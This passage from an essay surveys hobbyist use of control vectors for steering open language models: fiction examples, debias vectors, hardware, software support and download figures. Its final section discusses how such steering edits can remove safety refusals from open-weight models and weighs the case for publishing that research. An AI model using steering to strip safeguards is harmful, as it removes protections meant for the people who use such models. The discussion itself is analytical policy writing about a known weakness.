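gghfez, in *Kimi-K2.6-control-vectors*, built on jukofyork's method in 2026 and gives an example with the prompt "write a short story about a cat". With a nihilism vector, the model wrote about a cat who lives in a museum, indifferent to everyone, until its kidneys fail. With an optimism vector, it wrote about a brave kitten who comforts a widowed firefighter. The same vectors changed drawings of a cat and could change the colours of user interfaces. However, gghfez delayed two other pairs, on empathy and compassion, because they had failed in tests.

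Each pair comes with a third, "debias" vector, which users must apply along with one of the other two. It presumably moves the model to a neutral point first. Suppose optimistic stories score 8 along the direction, nihilistic ones score 2, and the model's ordinary stories score 7. The debias vector would subtract 2 to reach the midpoint of 5, and the user could then add or subtract 3. Without it, adding 3 would give 10, which is too optimistic, and subtracting 3 would give 4, which is not nihilistic enough.

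Steering suits fiction, as it does pictures, because the writer sees each result and can reduce the strength if the prose becomes incoherent. In *Sorcerer creative writing control vectors*, gghfez says that one model was somewhat difficult to steer with prompts and that vectors solved the problem. That is one user's reason for choosing vectors over prompts, but nobody seems to have compared the two with blind ratings.

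### What fits on one graphics card

A graphics card must hold the model, which takes about 14 GB for 7 billion weights, and any other data the program needs. Making a control vector as Vogel did only requires running the model forwards, so the program can discard most intermediate results as it goes. LoRA training has to keep many of them, so it is harder to run on a home computer.

According to jukofyork, one graphics card with 24 GB of memory should be enough to experiment with small and medium models. Some people have trained vectors by gradient descent at home. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes vectors trained on a 12 GB gaming card, using 1,250 to 20,000 sample conversations. Each run took between 15 minutes and about three hours.

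Many of the models that interest hobbyists now are much larger. The vectors for the difficult writing model were made on a data-centre graphics card, and Kimi K2.6 is far too big for a single consumer card. One person with better hardware can make a vector and share it with everyone else, and the files are tiny. gghfez's *GLM-4.6-control-vectors* offers files of 466,000 numbers, or less than 2 MB at 32-bit precision. But each user still needs a computer that can run the model.

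### Early curiosity and steady use

Interest in repeng grew fastest in its first year. Vogel's *repeng* (2024) had 493 stars on GitHub by December 2024, or about 45 a month since its creation, and its code had last changed in September. By January 2026 SourcePulse's *repeng* listed 675 stars, or about 14 more a month. At least one version of the library couldn't make vectors for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and this limit became more important as open models changed.

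Support for control vectors in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, has lasted better, though some of the work has been routine upkeep. The history of llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* (2024) shows that developers added a tool for making control vectors on 15 June 2024 and, ten days later, an option to use a simple mean instead of principal component analysis. In May 2025 they moved the generator into the folder of tools for end users. A more recent release, described in NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416*, extended support for control vectors to Qwen 3.5 and the other models that had lacked it.

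Software support for control vectors is less convenient than for LoRA. In a request on Good First Issue, a site that lists tasks from open-source projects, a user describes steering fiction with a home-made panel of sliders and having to restart the llama.cpp server after each change, although the server could already change the strength of LoRA adapters while running. According to gghfez's instructions in 2026, llama.cpp still had to load control vectors together with the model. A related program, ik_llama.cpp, can load and unload them at any time. For ExLlamaV2, which has no built-in support, someone wrote a wrapper that inserts jukofyork's vectors.

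Download counts give some idea of how many people use shared vectors. Besides gghfez's three sets, the table includes schnapper79's *control_vectors* and *Vivy1*, an experimental project with a vector for Gemma 4. It also includes jukofyork's *creative-writing-control-vectors-v2.5.1-EXPERIMENTAL*, which is meant to stop a model from writing that characters "steeled" themselves. Each count covers the month before the date shown.

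| Vectors | Date | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| jukofyork, against "steeled" | November 2024 | 60 |
| gghfez, for SorcererLM | March 2025 | 146 |
| schnapper79 | April 2025 | 90 |
| gghfez, for GLM 4.6 | March 2026 | 510 |
| gghfez, for Kimi K2.6 | May 2026 | 454 |
| *Vivy1*, for Gemma 4 | August 2026 | 11 |

The table doesn't show a trend, because it covers different vectors for different models, and the number of downloads may exceed the number of users, because one person can download a file several times. It does show that people were still downloading control vectors two years after Vogel's tutorial, though monthly downloads were in the hundreds, not the thousands. Users also depend heavily on a few volunteers, since gghfez made all three of the most popular sets in the table and based them on jukofyork's work.

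PromptLayer's *creative-writing-control-vectors-v3.0* gives a much higher figure, 246,637 downloads for jukofyork's main collection, without a date or explanation. The figure is hard to interpret, partly because it may count every file as a separate download. The collection covers many models, and each model would have 24 files if all eight pairs come with a debias vector. The total would then equal about 10,000 full sets of 24 files. The number of actual users could be lower still if some downloads were automated.

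Leino and Karlgren (2025) write in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors* that control vectors have recently become popular, and they test how robust the vectors are across languages.

In May 2026 the programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, released DwarfStar 4, a program for running a single open model, with steering built in. He wrote that he hadn't expected it to become popular so quickly. The program needs 96 or 128 GB of memory, so it suits an expensive Mac better than a gaming computer. Most users probably wanted it for the model rather than the steering, since antirez found the model good enough for serious work he would normally give to Claude or GPT.

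The release led Goedecke to ask, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, why so few people steer models. He points out that users lack access to commercial models' activations, that prompting competes with steering, and that large AI companies can train their models to behave as they want. He adds that until recently, few open models were good enough to be worth steering. The first steering example in DwarfStar 4 controlled how wordy the answers were, which a user can also do with a prompt.

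Goedecke also doubts that anyone will find a vector for intelligence. If GPT-2's activations at every layer were replaced with those of a much stronger model of the same design, the answers would improve, but only because the stronger model was producing them. He thinks a vector for "knows my codebase" would fail for a similar reason, since holding that much knowledge probably takes full fine-tuning. His argument applies less well to small edits that bring out an ability the model already has, and such edits have raised maths scores. Among hobbyists, though, the lasting demand has been for tone and style, and their reports show no broad gain in accuracy.

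### When users want a safeguard gone

Although Zou and colleagues denied that their work broadly improved capabilities, Vogel joked in a footnote to the tutorial that alignment research had led to better capabilities "once again". The tutorial has little evidence of better capabilities in the sense of accuracy, but it shows how quickly a method from safety research can become a general tool.

That matters more when the behaviour a user wants to change is a safeguard. As Goedecke acknowledges, an edit of this kind can remove safety refusals from open-weight models. So a finding that researchers had published to explain a safety behaviour also helped people who wanted to remove that behaviour.

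Steering gives control to whoever holds the weights, which is awkward for anyone who values it mainly as a control tool. Goodfire could withhold features and filter requests on its own servers, but the developer of an open model can't do either after releasing it. Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything new, so the risk is small if the model has no dangerous knowledge and grows as open models become more capable.

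One defense of publishing the research is that fine-tuning could already remove refusals, so the research gave people another way to do the same thing. This is a fair point about determined attackers, who would have managed without it. It's less convincing for everyone else, because the ease that makes control vectors attractive to a novelist with one graphics card can also bring in people who would never have collected examples and trained a model.

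The other reply is that publication showed developers a weakness they needed to know about. Refusals that anyone with the weights can remove were never strong protection, and a developer who believed otherwise might have released a dangerous model with too much confidence. After publication, developers could test for the weakness and consider it when deciding whether to release the weights. This reply seems stronger, but knowing about the weakness helps only with models that developers haven't yet released, since they can't recall copies people have already downloaded.
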